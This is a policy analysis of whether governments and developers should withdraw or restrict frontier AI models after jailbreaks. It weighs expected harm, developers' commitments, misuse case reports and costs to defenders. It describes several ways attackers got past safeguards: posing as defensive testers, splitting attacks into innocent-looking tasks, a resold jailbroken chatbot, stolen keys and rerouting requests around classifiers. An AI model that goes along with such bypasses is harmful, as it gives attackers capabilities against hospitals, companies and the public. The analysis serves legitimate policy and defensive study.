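Most cyberattacks cost their victims a limited amount, but a few could be disastrous. OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for cases in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Such cases can account for most of the expected harm even if they are very unlikely.

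If one successful attack in 100 did $1 billion of damage and the rest did $2 million each, the average harm would be about $12 million. Withdrawal would then prevent $6 million of damage a day, twice its cost, even with the small capability gain. The average would be the same if one success in 10,000 did $100 billion of damage.

These two assumptions have the same effect on the sum, but one is much harder to check. With one extra success a day, a $1 billion disaster would happen about every three months, and people would soon know about it. A $100 billion disaster would happen about once in 27 years, so even a decade without one would be almost no evidence about whether the risk was real.

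It is better to judge the risk of a disaster by looking for a specific way it could happen. An official who fears an attack on the power grid, for instance, can ask testers whether the jailbroken model gets further than other tools against a copy of the grid's control systems. Without a specific threat to test, people can justify withdrawing a model by assuming a large enough disaster, or keeping it online by pointing out that no such disaster has happened, and neither side has much evidence.

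Average harm is also an incomplete measure. The rule treats one attack that does $100 billion of damage as equal to 50,000 attacks that do $2 million each. But a country can absorb many small losses more easily than a single attack that disables its hospitals or banks for weeks, and money can't bring back people who die. A government can reasonably give extra weight to the largest harms, provided it gives the same weight to large attacks that a withdrawn model would have helped prevent.

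### Deciding without knowing the capability gain

When officials first hear of a jailbreak, they usually have only a rough idea of u. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it is 0.05 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.14, so withdrawal would prevent an expected $2.8 million of damage a day at a cost of $3 million. If they raised the 20% to 25%, the expected benefit would exceed the cost. Few people could tell from one report which percentage was right.

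A test would help far more than further debate. If it revealed the true u, officials could leave the model online if the gain was small and withdraw it if the gain was large. Withdrawing it in the second case would be worth $7 million a day. Since officials think a large gain has a 20% chance, the test result is worth an average of $1.4 million for each day the decision covers. Taking the model offline during the test would have an expected net cost of only $0.2 million a day.

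A brief pause in public access to test a jailbreak can be reasonable even when the jailbreak will probably turn out to be minor. The pause should last only as long as the test. Officials don't always need one, because the developer and government testers can study a model while the public is using it.

The missing test of the Amazon technique would have been fairly simple. Testers could have given Fable difficult software containing unpublished flaws, asked it to "fix this code", and compared the results with those of other available models.

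### The precautionary argument

Some would say that officials should not have to estimate u. When a technology could cause a catastrophe and nobody can work out how likely that is, officials should restrict it until the developer shows that it is safe. Governments already take roughly this approach to new medicines. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else and profits from selling it, so it seems fair that it should produce the evidence. If officials waited for evidence of harm, they might also act only after the catastrophe had happened.

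Recent experience gives this argument some support. UK AISI says it has had to raise its forecasts of cyber capability repeatedly this year, and two models defeated its hardest cyber range the first time AISI used it. If experts keep underestimating what models can do, they may also be underestimating how much risk a jailbreak adds.

Withdrawing a model can also contribute to a catastrophe, because defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, which runs much of the world's infrastructure, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI,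 part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Unlike the NCSC, OpenAI would like to sell its models to those defenders. If a withdrawn model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software, withdrawing it could leave that hospital's patients less safe.

The argument would also justify restricting nearly every new model, because expert testers can jailbreak practically all models and the capability gain from each new one is uncertain. A government that withdrew only one model would need another reason for choosing it. No developer could fully prove that its model is safe.

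Precaution is much more convincing as a reason for a short pause with a stated end. The case for a pause is strongest when the model is far ahead of its substitutes, the jailbreak works across a wide range of dangerous tasks, and the developer has no fix ready. Zero Energy suggests that a model can be far ahead of one released a few months earlier. But officials should say at the start what evidence would end the pause, which the June directive did not do.

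### What developers have promised to do

Developers could have decided in advance what to do if a model's safeguards failed, but their published commitments are much clearer about when to release a model than about when to withdraw one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 companies it compared, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, had set conditions for halting deployment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these as commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards. With a jailbreak, the company learns that its safeguards don't work only after it has released the model. The reason for stopping is the same, but that wording leaves the company room to keep the model online.

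Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The change came in the February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to match competitors' protections if those were more effective and cost about the same. GovAI was concerned at first that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

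Anthropic made a more specific promise about jailbreaks when Fable returned. For the most severe class, it says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic does not say that these mitigations would include withdrawing the model, though it is hard to think of a case that would justify withdrawal more. It also promised to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to notify the government quickly of significant findings.

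OpenAI's clearest commitment applies before release. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it does not deploy models with High capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Astra is rated Critical, a level above High. If its safeguards failed completely, OpenAI would be running a model it would not have released in that condition.

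OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks from models already on the market. Blockport reports that under OpenAI's incident plan, staff investigate the cause, scope and impact of a problem and take steps to contain it. Those steps could include withdrawing a model, but Blockport mentions no level of harm at which OpenAI would have to do so.

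According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities can go on general release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A jailbreak that disproved it would remove the grounds for approval, but the requirement ConductAtlas describes applies only before release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", which would favour fixing a minor jailbreak over withdrawing the model but doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal.

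None of these commitments specifies a kind of jailbreak that would require the company to withdraw a model. Developers have a good reason to avoid a simple trigger. If OpenAI had promised to withdraw any model with a universal jailbreak, it could hardly have kept GPT-5.6 on sale, because UK AISI found one in every round of testing. A better trigger would combine several conditions. For example, a developer might promise to suspend the affected functions if a universal jailbreak became public, gave attackers much more help than other models did, and remained unfixed after two days. The developer would have little need to take the whole model offline if it could block all cyber requests for a week.

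### How recalls and software patches handle known defects

Carmakers and software companies regularly deal with known defects, but they rarely stop people from using the product. When a US carmaker finds a safety defect, it must tell the regulator and the owners and offer a free remedy. Dealers may not sell new cars with the defect until they are repaired, but most owners keep driving theirs while they wait for the repair.

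The exceptions involve a high chance of severe harm. In 2016 the US road safety regulator urged owners of certain 2001 to 2003 Honda and Acura cars to stop driving them until a dealer had replaced the airbags. Tests had shown that the Takata inflators in these cars had as much as a 50% chance of rupturing if a crash set them off, which could spray metal at the people inside. The regulator did not ask everyone with a recalled Takata airbag to stop driving, because the risk in most of the other cars was much lower.

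Software companies normally fix flaws by publishing a patch for customers to install, and the products stay in use. A single update now sometimes fixes hundreds of flaws. Patching quickly has become more important as AI makes flaws easier to find. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

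Officials occasionally order people to disconnect a product. In early 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect Ivanti's remote-access products. CISA knew that attackers were already exploiting flaws in the products and had found ways around Ivanti's first protective measures. It told agencies they could reconnect the products after rebuilding and updating them. The public record of the Fable order contains no evidence of real attacks, no evidence that a temporary fix was failing, and no instructions for restoring access.

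Jailbreaks differ from car defects in ways that affect whether to restrict access. Unlike a driver with a faulty airbag, a criminal with a working jailbreak doesn't want it fixed, and the people harmed are strangers who never agreed to the risk. Warning users is therefore useless, and officials have more reason to act quickly than they would with most car defects. A hosted model is much quicker to repair than a fleet of recalled cars, but the repair is harder to verify. A developer can only report how many of the rewordings it tried were blocked, while a mechanic can confirm that a new airbag is in place.

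## Do restrictions keep dangerous capabilities from attackers?

Restrictions slow attackers down and sometimes push them onto weaker models, but they seldom keep out determined attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind one covert service, and its operator was using Claude again within days. Developers have published good evidence of what attackers did with hosted models, but much weaker evidence of what bans prevented. The rule for comparing harm with loss depends on e, the share of the extra harm that a restriction stops, and with such weak evidence any value for e is mostly a guess.

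### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers obtained passwords, system details and internal data. In one operation, Claude also created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return.

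The jailbreak was simple. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers had to check Claude's results, however, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a critical discovery.

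Claude's refusal training did not stop the campaign, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered its monitoring. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities. Before the bans, the group had apparently passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a company's network, so the warnings may have helped the victims more than the bans did.

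AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models so they can get help repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks.

### What the 2026 reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involve much larger thefts than the 2025 campaign. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, they went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban a day later would not prevent a breach that fast, though it may protect later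 victims.

Attackers can also keep what a model has made for them after they lose access to it. A Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already stored its working exploits in a private collection. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further design work but did not stop the surveillance.

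A safety classifier flagged some of these operations, Anthropic's investigators found others, and outside researchers alerted the company to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Refusals helped most against people who were open about what they wanted. Claude granted one in ten of an Iranian attacker's plainly malicious requests, but the attacker did better by splitting the work into harmless-looking web development tasks over several sessions.

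OpenAI's recent cases mostly concern propaganda and fraud. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images criticising American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Most of their posts attracted little or no attention, so banning the accounts probably prevented little harm.

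A later OpenAI case shows that much of an operation can continue without the model. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local employees, who could have kept writing without ChatGPT. They apparently did not know whom they were working for.

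OpenAI sometimes gets evidence from outside its own systems. OpenAI (2025) linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminals after seeing them post about their work in a Telegram channel. The operator had used several accounts at once. In August 2026, after finding romance and investment scams run from Poipet in Cambodia, OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations is sensible because scammers who are only banned can sign up again.

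The most important case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a mass attack that criminals were planning, using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find and exploit it, partly because the attack script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, so it had no account to ban. It told the software's maker about the flaw and says this "may have prevented" the attack. If it did, repairing the software stopped an attack that no restriction on Gemini could have stopped.

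### The absence of Fable from the record

Anthropic describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, an attempt at distillation. The company says the safeguards on both models greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them.

That is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Fable was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months the cases cover. The cases are also not a full count of misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and cannot report misuse it failed to detect. And attackers who had built their tools around Claude Opus had little reason to switch quickly to a model that blocked more of their requests.

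### Ways around a restriction

**Resold access.** Kriminal is a chatbot sold openly to criminals, with a public price list. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the security firm ThreatDown traced it in August 2026 to Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Kriminal's code named Grok as its main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers pressed it. It also revealed text, added to every request, that tells the model to answer regardless of legality or content. The code also lists Claude, but ThreatDown found no other evidence that Kriminal uses it.

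Kriminal's paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, because the operator has done it for them. A developer that closes the accounts behind such a service could therefore cut off many users at once. But Kriminal also lists models from Meta and Mistral, which it could presumably rely on more heavily if it lost Grok. The operator claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Those figures are unverified and, even if accurate, amount to only about eight messages per user.

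Buying resold access is risky. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Country limits and identity checks do little against stolen API keys, because the keys' real owners have already passed them. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with these keys, which work like passwords for software. A French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker's requests blend in with the owner's.

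**False identities.** Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a China-linked group had tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts, passes the tests meant to block bots and confirms the accounts by text message. Another group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one hardly interrupts its work. Checking identity documents would make this harder but not impossible. Anthropic describes a criminal who lured people to a copy of another service's identity check. The victims completed the real check through the copy, and the criminal took over the verified session.

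Limiting a model to selected partners helps only if the partners' access is secure. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised users gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April 2026 using information from a data breach. They may not have needed a jailbreak, because Mythos has lighter safeguards. Anthropic reports no malicious activity on Mythos, so either these users did little with it or the company missed what they did.

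A restricted programme can also withstand a serious attack. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked one AI vendor's automated test system into revealing its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes and that all failed.

**Other models.** An attacker who loses one model can try another, and many already use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title again noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

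### What people did when a model blocked them

The most detailed record of what happens after a ban concerns a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

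Anthropic traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of researchers. It banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised their location. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The research continued, and the operator also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. One test was designed to fail if a question that Claude would refuse reached Claude.

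The ban seems to have caused a delay of a few days. The classifier had a more lasting effect, because the operator stopped sending Claude requests that the classifier would block. How much this set the scientists back depends on how good the other models' answers were, which Anthropic could not measure.

The strongest example in favor of restrictions is a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all of them with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the researcher used these models because of the classifiers on its stronger ones. It estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The restriction didn't stop the research or prevent the researcher from using Claude, but it probably reduced the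 capability gain. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, though there is little doubt that the two models are weak.

The one distillation case that involved Fable is similar. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to use Fable's answers to improve their own model's cyber abilities. They gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they switched expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Part of Zhipu's activity took place in June, when Fable was offline for more than two weeks, so the shutdown may also have contributed to the switch.

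This is direct evidence that a safeguard changed what people did. It is also evidence that the safeguard moved some activity to another model, since Zhipu got at least some of what it wanted from a competitor. Strong safeguards on one model protect the public less when a comparable model has weak ones.

### How long a restriction can matter

A restriction on a hosted model stops being useful once attackers can download an equally capable one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading models. If that is still true, a downloadable model should match Claude Mythos Preview by about April 2027 and Fable 5 by about June. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, about 5% of a one-year lead.

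That estimate is for general ability, and the gap in cyber tasks may be larger or smaller. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on UK AISI's hardest cyber range, but GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, mastered it. If open-weight models improve in similar jumps, one that is only a few months behind could be nearly useless against a well-defended network. It might still do as well as the leading model against a neglected network, which fits the NCSC's report that attackers are already using cheap open models.

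Some attackers already run models locally. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences was also running a model on an internal network. OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. OpenAI finds it ironic that the two groups it banned had chosen an American model, and doesn't know why they did.

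Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may shorten the gap. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, and attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the company. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tied more than 15,000 accounts to a coordinated attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT.

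Anthropic adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects, and that it lacks Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in making the copying look important. But if it is right, a developer trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to stop large-scale copying of harmless answers as well as block dangerous ones.

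### What is measured and what is inferred

| Quantity | What investigators have recorded | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | Nearly 5,000 in Alibaba's first pool, and 16 belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units | How many people lost access for good |
| Cost of a bypass | About $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests | What skilled attackers pay, or what access through a stolen key costs |
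| Time gained | A few days, in the case of the virology platform | The usual delay after a ban |
| Ability lost | The bird flu researcher had to use two weak models | How much this slowed the research |
| Attacks prevented | One that Google Threat Intelligence Group "may have prevented" by reporting a software flaw | How many others there were, if any |

The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of safety. A large number can mean that a developer is good at catching attackers, or that attackers can open new accounts so easily that losing thousands hardly matters. The second explanation fits Alibaba better. The number would be more useful if developers also published how many of the people behind the accounts came back, and how soon.

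A higher cost deters some people. A $14,000 bypass is too expensive for many petty criminals, but not for an intelligence service or a criminal gang that expects to extort $1 million. FAR.AI's figure is the cost of finding a jailbreak, and one person can pay that and then share the jailbreak with thousands of others. Kriminal's customers pay $12.99 because its operator has spread the cost among them.

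### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

A developer knows which accounts it closed, but it has no record of any attacks that this prevented. When an account becomes inactive, its owner may have given up, moved to another model, opened a new account or finished the attack. The developer usually sees only the activity on its own service. A hospital that would have been the next target doesn't know it was spared, and many victims never find out which model the attacker used.

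Even a full list of attacks might not reveal the effect of a restriction, because the number of attacks varies by chance. Suppose researchers compare two equally long periods, one before and one after a restriction that prevents 5% of attacks. If attacks happen independently, the researchers would need about 3,200 in each period to clearly distinguish that drop from chance variation. With only 100 attacks in each period, they couldn't tell whether a drop of five was due to the restriction or to chance.

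Fable's 19 days offline would make a poor natural experiment, even though the model disappeared for everyone on the same night. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few attackers can have come to depend on it, and researchers have almost no earlier period for comparison. Claude Opus stayed available during the shutdown, and the Fable that returned on 1 July had a new classifier. Attacks in that period could also have used flaws that a model had found earlier. Anthropic's September report covers the period but describes misuse case by case, which doesn't show whether attackers moved to other models in June and came back in July.

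With Anthropic's logs, researchers could still check whether accounts that had sent Fable suspicious cyber requests in its first three days sent more of them to Opus after the shutdown, compared with similar accounts that had never used Fable. An increase would be evidence of displacement, but a decrease would be hard to interpret because the attackers might have moved to a competitor's model.

### A study that could estimate them

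Developers could learn much more from restrictions they plan in advance. For example, a company introducing a stricter cyber classifier could first ban known attackers, then randomly divide the remaining higher-risk accounts into two groups. One group would get the new classifier immediately and the other a month later. The delay should be easier to justify than deliberately removing a safeguard, since nobody would have less protection than before.

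Random assignment matters because developers normally restrict the accounts that worry them most. If those accounts still caused more harm than others, the restriction might look useless or harmful even though it had helped.

Researchers would then calculate two numbers:

misuse prevented on the model = misuse in the delayed group − misuse in the restricted group

net misuse prevented = misuse prevented on the model − extra misuse that the restricted group moves elsewhere

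For example, suppose each group has 1,000 accounts. The model helps 40 people with an attack in the delayed group and 10 in the restricted group, a difference of 30. If the classifier led 20 people in the restricted group to get equally good help from another model, it prevented only 10 cases, and a developer looking only at its own logs would report three times the true benefit.

Other developers would therefore have to help trace people who moved. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some findings about attackers with other companies, but a study would need them to share consistently and give an independent researcher access to the records. The researcher would also have to keep linked accounts in the same group. Otherwise, someone like the operator of Alibaba's pools could have accounts in both groups and shift requests from one to the other. The study still couldn't trace people who moved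 to open-weight models on private computers, because those models send no records to anyone.

Prices in criminal markets could provide some of the missing evidence. If a restriction makes a model harder to reach, resold access to it should become more expensive relative to similar models. Researchers could also count how often the malware and servers linked to each group appear in later attacks. This would be a closer measure of real harm than the number of forbidden answers a model gives.

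Such a study could estimate the effect on common crimes such as data theft and fraud, but it could hardly do so for the rarest and worst attacks. If one account in a million belonged to someone capable of disabling a power grid, a trial with 2,000 accounts would almost certainly not include such a person.

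## What do restrictions cost defenders, and can verified access avoid the cost?

Restrictions slow defenders down and sometimes deny them their best tools, because finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it. The 19 days that Fable 5 spent offline probably did modest harm. The stricter filtering introduced on its return may do more, since it has no end date. Verified access can prevent most of that harm for organisations that qualify. Volunteers and independent researchers get a more limited version of it, and the developer decides who qualifies for what.

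### Why attackers and defenders need the same skill

Suppose a hospital's booking page accepts whatever a visitor types into the name box without checking it, and one oddly worded entry makes the page display every patient's record. To repair the page, a programmer has to find that entry and understand why it works. They then change the code and type the entry again, because that is the most convincing test of the repair. Someone who types the same entry into another hospital's unrepaired page is stealing medical records.

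Finding, fixing and testing therefore all produce knowledge that an attacker can use. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) argues on behalf of the developers that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps both attackers who want to exploit it and defenders who want to patch it before it is exploited. Anthropic notes that people sometimes build exploits by studying a finished patch, so it stops Fable from generating exploits automatically.

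Attack and defence diverge at later stages. Ransomware and hidden channels for controlling hijacked machines help attackers far more than defenders, so Anthropic blocks them outright. Some overlap remains, because security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software and smuggling data out of a network, both of which Anthropic also prohibits. The company holds that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws and reporting them responsibly, and points out that the US government has long taken the same position. An export control prompted by a request to repair some code is somewhat at odds with that position.

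### The security professionals' objection

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, wrote for Luta Security that the researchers' prompts worked because they were defensive requests. In her view, developers can't remove the ability those prompts relied on without making the model worse at fixing code and checking the fixes.

She is right about the ability, but a developer can stop people from using a skill without removing it from the model. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique, and the model underneath can still repair code. Blocking hurts people whose honest requests look like the blocked ones. If nobody can separate defence from attack inside the model, the remaining option is to separate defenders from attackers among its users, which is the aim of verified access.

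Two days after the shutdown, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter to Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that evening, including people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

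Stamos told Axios that officials seemed alarmed by Fable's ability to write proofs of concept. These can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but they also show a security team what it has to protect. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help, and that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. Since Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model, this can only be a claim about what Fable's safeguards let through, and officials doubted that claim.

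The letter's signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that several other models could do the same code review. Defenders could have used those models too, which weakens the argument that losing Fable hurt them. Fable may have done the work faster or better, in which case losing it did hurt. But the signatories can't use one comparison to show both that attackers gained nothing from Fable and that defenders lost a great deal without it.

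### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris had seen export controls restrict defenders before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an international agreement on export controls for weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", a category meant for hacking tools. Moussouris writes that the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, the work of containing an attack and repairing the damage. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence before explaining it to that company, which would have delayed the fix. Moussouris served in the US group of technical experts that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

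Like the Wassenaar rule, the June directive restricted who could receive a technology, whatever they meant to do with it, so an American bank with one foreign engineer on its security team would have needed a licence for that engineer. But the Wassenaar rule covered a whole category of software and affected defenders for years, whereas the directive named two products and lasted 19 days. The precedent is good evidence that export rules restrict defenders by accident, but much weaker evidence of how badly the directive hurt them.

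### Does a short interruption matter?

A supporter of the shutdown could reply that a short loss of access does defenders little harm if attackers lose the model too. Many flaws are very old. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding it 19 days later would have mattered only if an attacker had found it in those 19 days.

Whether attackers get there first depends on how fast each side searches. If both sides search independently and at a steady rate, then

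chance that defenders find a flaw first = d ÷ (d + a)

where d is the rate at which defenders find such flaws and a is the rate for attackers. If defenders are three times as fast, they come first 75% of the time. A restriction that halves both rates leaves the figure at 75%. A restriction that halves the defenders' rate but slows attackers by only a tenth lowers it to about 63%.

The June shutdown probably affected attackers and defenders more equally than its critics allow. The model was off for everyone, so stolen keys and resold accounts were useless too. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris accepts that the shutdown inconvenienced America's adversaries, but says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. Defenders could also use those models. A lasting limit by nationality or approval burdens defenders more than attackers,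 because criminals will get around it with borrowed accounts and law-abiding companies mostly won't.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that defenders' progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI had found, rather than on finding more. If maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, a 19-day gap in new ones might even have eased their workload.

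This reply is strong but incomplete, because a model that finds flaws can also help write and test the patches. Timing may also matter more this year than it used to. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an industry letter from August, warned that defenders have only "a limited window". If that window lasts six months, 19 days is about a tenth of it.

### What the restrictions cost in practice

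The harm to defenders from the 19 days mostly has to be inferred. Fable was too new for many people to depend on it. Losing Mythos 5 was potentially more serious, because Glasswing partners were using Mythos models to search their own software. Approved American organisations waited two weeks to get the model back, and foreign partners waited longer.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, or roughly 1,100 a day. As an upper limit, stopping all that work for two weeks would have delayed the discovery of about 15,000 flaws. The real number must be much smaller, because partners still had Claude Opus and other companies' models, and may have been able to go back to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

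The new classifier's false positives have lasted longer. Anthropic has admitted to them, but Infosecurity Magazine's report of the admission gives no figure. Anthropic's list of benign work includes reading system logs, installing patches, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this, and regards the blocks that do occur as part of the safety margin.

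The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 may make little difference to a user doing routine debugging. Defenders lose the most on difficult problems, where they have the most reason to want Fable.

Moussouris mocks the filters by citing a question about bee flatulence that triggered the biological weapons filter, but this is a single anecdote about a different classifier. Her more serious worry is that every American developer now has a reason to filter too much, to avoid being the next company the government singles out. The incentive is real, but she offers no evidence that developers have acted on it.

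Anthropic has since loosened its rules for some users. In August it let business customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, run scans on Mythos 5, and began building the model into other companies' security tools. In October it opened Mythos-class models to a wider group of vetted security teams. These changes don't help ordinary Fable users whose debugging requests look suspicious, unless they apply for special access.

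### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. The episode, known as PHP2Shell, shows what defenders can do with AI and how little time they may have.

PHP's first outside security audit in several years found one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why nobody fixed it. Every possible fix risked breaking existing websites, slowing them down or forcing changes to other people's extensions. Only a few developers understood the code well enough, and nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

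In August 2026 the security company Calif showed that an attacker could exploit a flaw in PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the flaw with help from GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) adds that Calif developed working exploits. The PHP Foundation made the repair its security team's top priority from the day Calif's report arrived.

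PHP's developers already knew about the flaw, so the useful new information was proof that someone could exploit it. If every model had refused to help develop exploits, as Anthropic wants Fable to, PHP's engineers might still be arguing about the flaw. But the exploit would have been just as useful to an attacker.

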